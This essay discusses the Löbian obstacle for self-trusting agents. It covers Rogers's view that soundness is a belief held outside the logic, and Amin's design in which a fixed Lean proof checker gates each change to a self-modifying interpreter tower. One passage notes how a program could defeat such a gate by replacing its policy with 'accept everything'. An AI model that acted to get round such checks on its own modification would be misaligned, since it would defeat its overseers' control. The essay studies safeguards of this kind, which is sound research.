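In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers argues that soundness is not something to prove inside a formal language. An agent's logic L consists of symbols and rules for using them, and a separate map, which Rogers calls the semantics, connects its formulas to the world. Soundness depends on both, so L alone can't guarantee it. For example, a chess program may follow its rules of inference perfectly and still draw false conclusions about real games because it was never given the rule for castling.

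Rogers concludes that any agent that acts on its reasoning must hold a "metalogical" belief, outside L, that L is sound. Such an agent will expect the conclusion of any proof in L to be true, whether it found the proof itself or got it from someone else. Rogers says this dissolves the Löbian obstacle, but that the agent can't make this belief an axiom of a larger logic L′, because Löb's theorem would make L′ inconsistent.

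A commenter replied that this happens only if the new axiom covers L′ itself. Adding only the axiom that L is sound is harmless, but L′ then trusts L and not itself, like T⁺. An agent with the metalogical belief can trust a reasoner that uses only L, but not one that also relies on the same belief, such as its own future self.

Rogers answered that if agent A builds agent B to find proofs in L, it doesn't matter what B believes. A can use any valid proof in L, even if B also accepts contradictory axioms. Both agents may have the larger logic L′, as long as they accept only proofs in L.

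This answer works for an assistant that only finds proofs, as when M reasons in T⁺ and its assistant searches for proofs in T. A problem arises when B has to do A's whole job. Suppose B has its own assistant, C, which reports that it has found a proof in L that a valve is safe. If B opens the valve without reading the proof, it is relying on its belief that L is sound, and that step isn't a proof in L. A can forbid B to rely on such reports, which makes B less capable than A. Or A can allow it, but then A has to trust B's reasoning in L′.

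Later, Rogers argued that any definition of trust on which an agent can't trust itself must be bad, since people trust their own reasoning all the time. Rogers also considered it a separate problem whether B would act on its proofs in a way that A approves of. The commenter thought a solution to the obstacle had to let A actually decide to delegate to B. This seems right, because changing the definition of trust doesn't help A decide whether to switch B on.

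The commenter also asked what the agent would do differently because of its metalogical belief, and Rogers replied that its reasoning would stay the same. But a belief that never affects the agent's actions can't help it approve a successor. If the belief does affect them, some rule must determine how, like the rule that lets Weaver's machine act on assertible sentences. The agent then has to decide whether to trust successors that follow that rule. A belief about L covers only one theory. To cover such successors too, the belief would have to apply to L′ and any further logic they might use, so it would still need a variable over theories, though now outside the language.

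Rogers has a more promising suggestion about where the belief comes from, which is that the agent should start out less than certain that its reasoning is sound and test it against the world. When a conclusion turns out to be false, the agent can change its logic, its interpretation of the symbols, or its view of where the logic applies. A chess program whose opponent castles can learn that its list of rules was incomplete. Such evidence can reveal mistakes that no proof in L would. However, it provides little information about kinds of reasoning the agent hasn't tried, and it won't reveal a contradiction whose shortest proof is too long to find.

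### A fixed checker and a fixed property

Amin's proposal for self-modifying software requires something other than soundness. The design consists of a system that can change, a gate that accepts or rejects each change, and a proposer that suggests changes and supplies the evidence the gate requires. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program, and nobody has to trust it.

Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Level 0 is the user's program, level 1 interprets level 0, level 2 interprets level 1, and so on. The rule for evaluating an expression such as (+ 1 2) is ordinary data at level 1, so a program at level 0 can request a change to how its own code runs.

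The gate accepts a change only with a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that the changed interpreter is a conservative extension of the old one. Roughly, this means that whatever worked before must still give the same result. For example, the gate accepts a change that makes a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that doubles every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6.

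The gate checks changes one at a time, but it guarantees that the system remains a conservative extension of the original after any number of changes. If the second version preserves everything the first did, and the third preserves everything the second did, then the third preserves everything the first did.

The proof is harder because interpreters call themselves, so a new rule can affect a calculation at many points. *lean emerald*, a Lean project that verifies a tower of this kind, compares two evaluations side by side and shows by induction that they agree. Each evaluation has a limited number of steps, so the proof also uses a lemma stating that raising the limit doesn't change a result already obtained.

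None of this requires Lean to prove its own soundness. The general theorem is about changes that have the required property, and each accepted change comes with a Lean proof of that property. The people who rely on Lean infer, outside Lean, that a conclusion is true because the checker accepted its proof. The theorem still quantifies over programs, since it covers changes nobody has proposed yet. But it doesn't need a variable over theories, because all the proofs are in one logic and go through one checker.

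That checker has to stay fixed. The gates can change, because each gate's policy is data at the level above. A program can modify that data only through the gate one level up. But a program that could replace a policy with "accept everything" could then install the rule that doubles every result. In the Lean project *lean grey*, a program can replace a policy only with one from a given table. The project's main safety theorem applies only to towers that meet a condition called SafeEvolution.

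A gate could in principle admit new theories as well as new interpreters, and Amin lists new axiom schemas among the possible changes. Lean's logic is much stronger than PA, so a gate could require a Lean proof that a new theory of arithmetic is sound. PA would pass, as would PA plus reflection for PA, and the theories produced by many further rounds of adding reflection. Only a replacement for Lean's own checker would need a different test, such as Milawa's.

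Requiring a system to keep its old behaviour also preserves any flaws in that behaviour. Every conservative extension of Yudkowsky's shock machine still delivers the shocks. If the original interpreter mistakenly gave 4 for (+ 1 2), the gate would reject any correction. Designers could choose a different property, such as "the controller keeps the valve closed", which would allow repairs to everything else. But they have to state the property precisely before they can require proofs of it.
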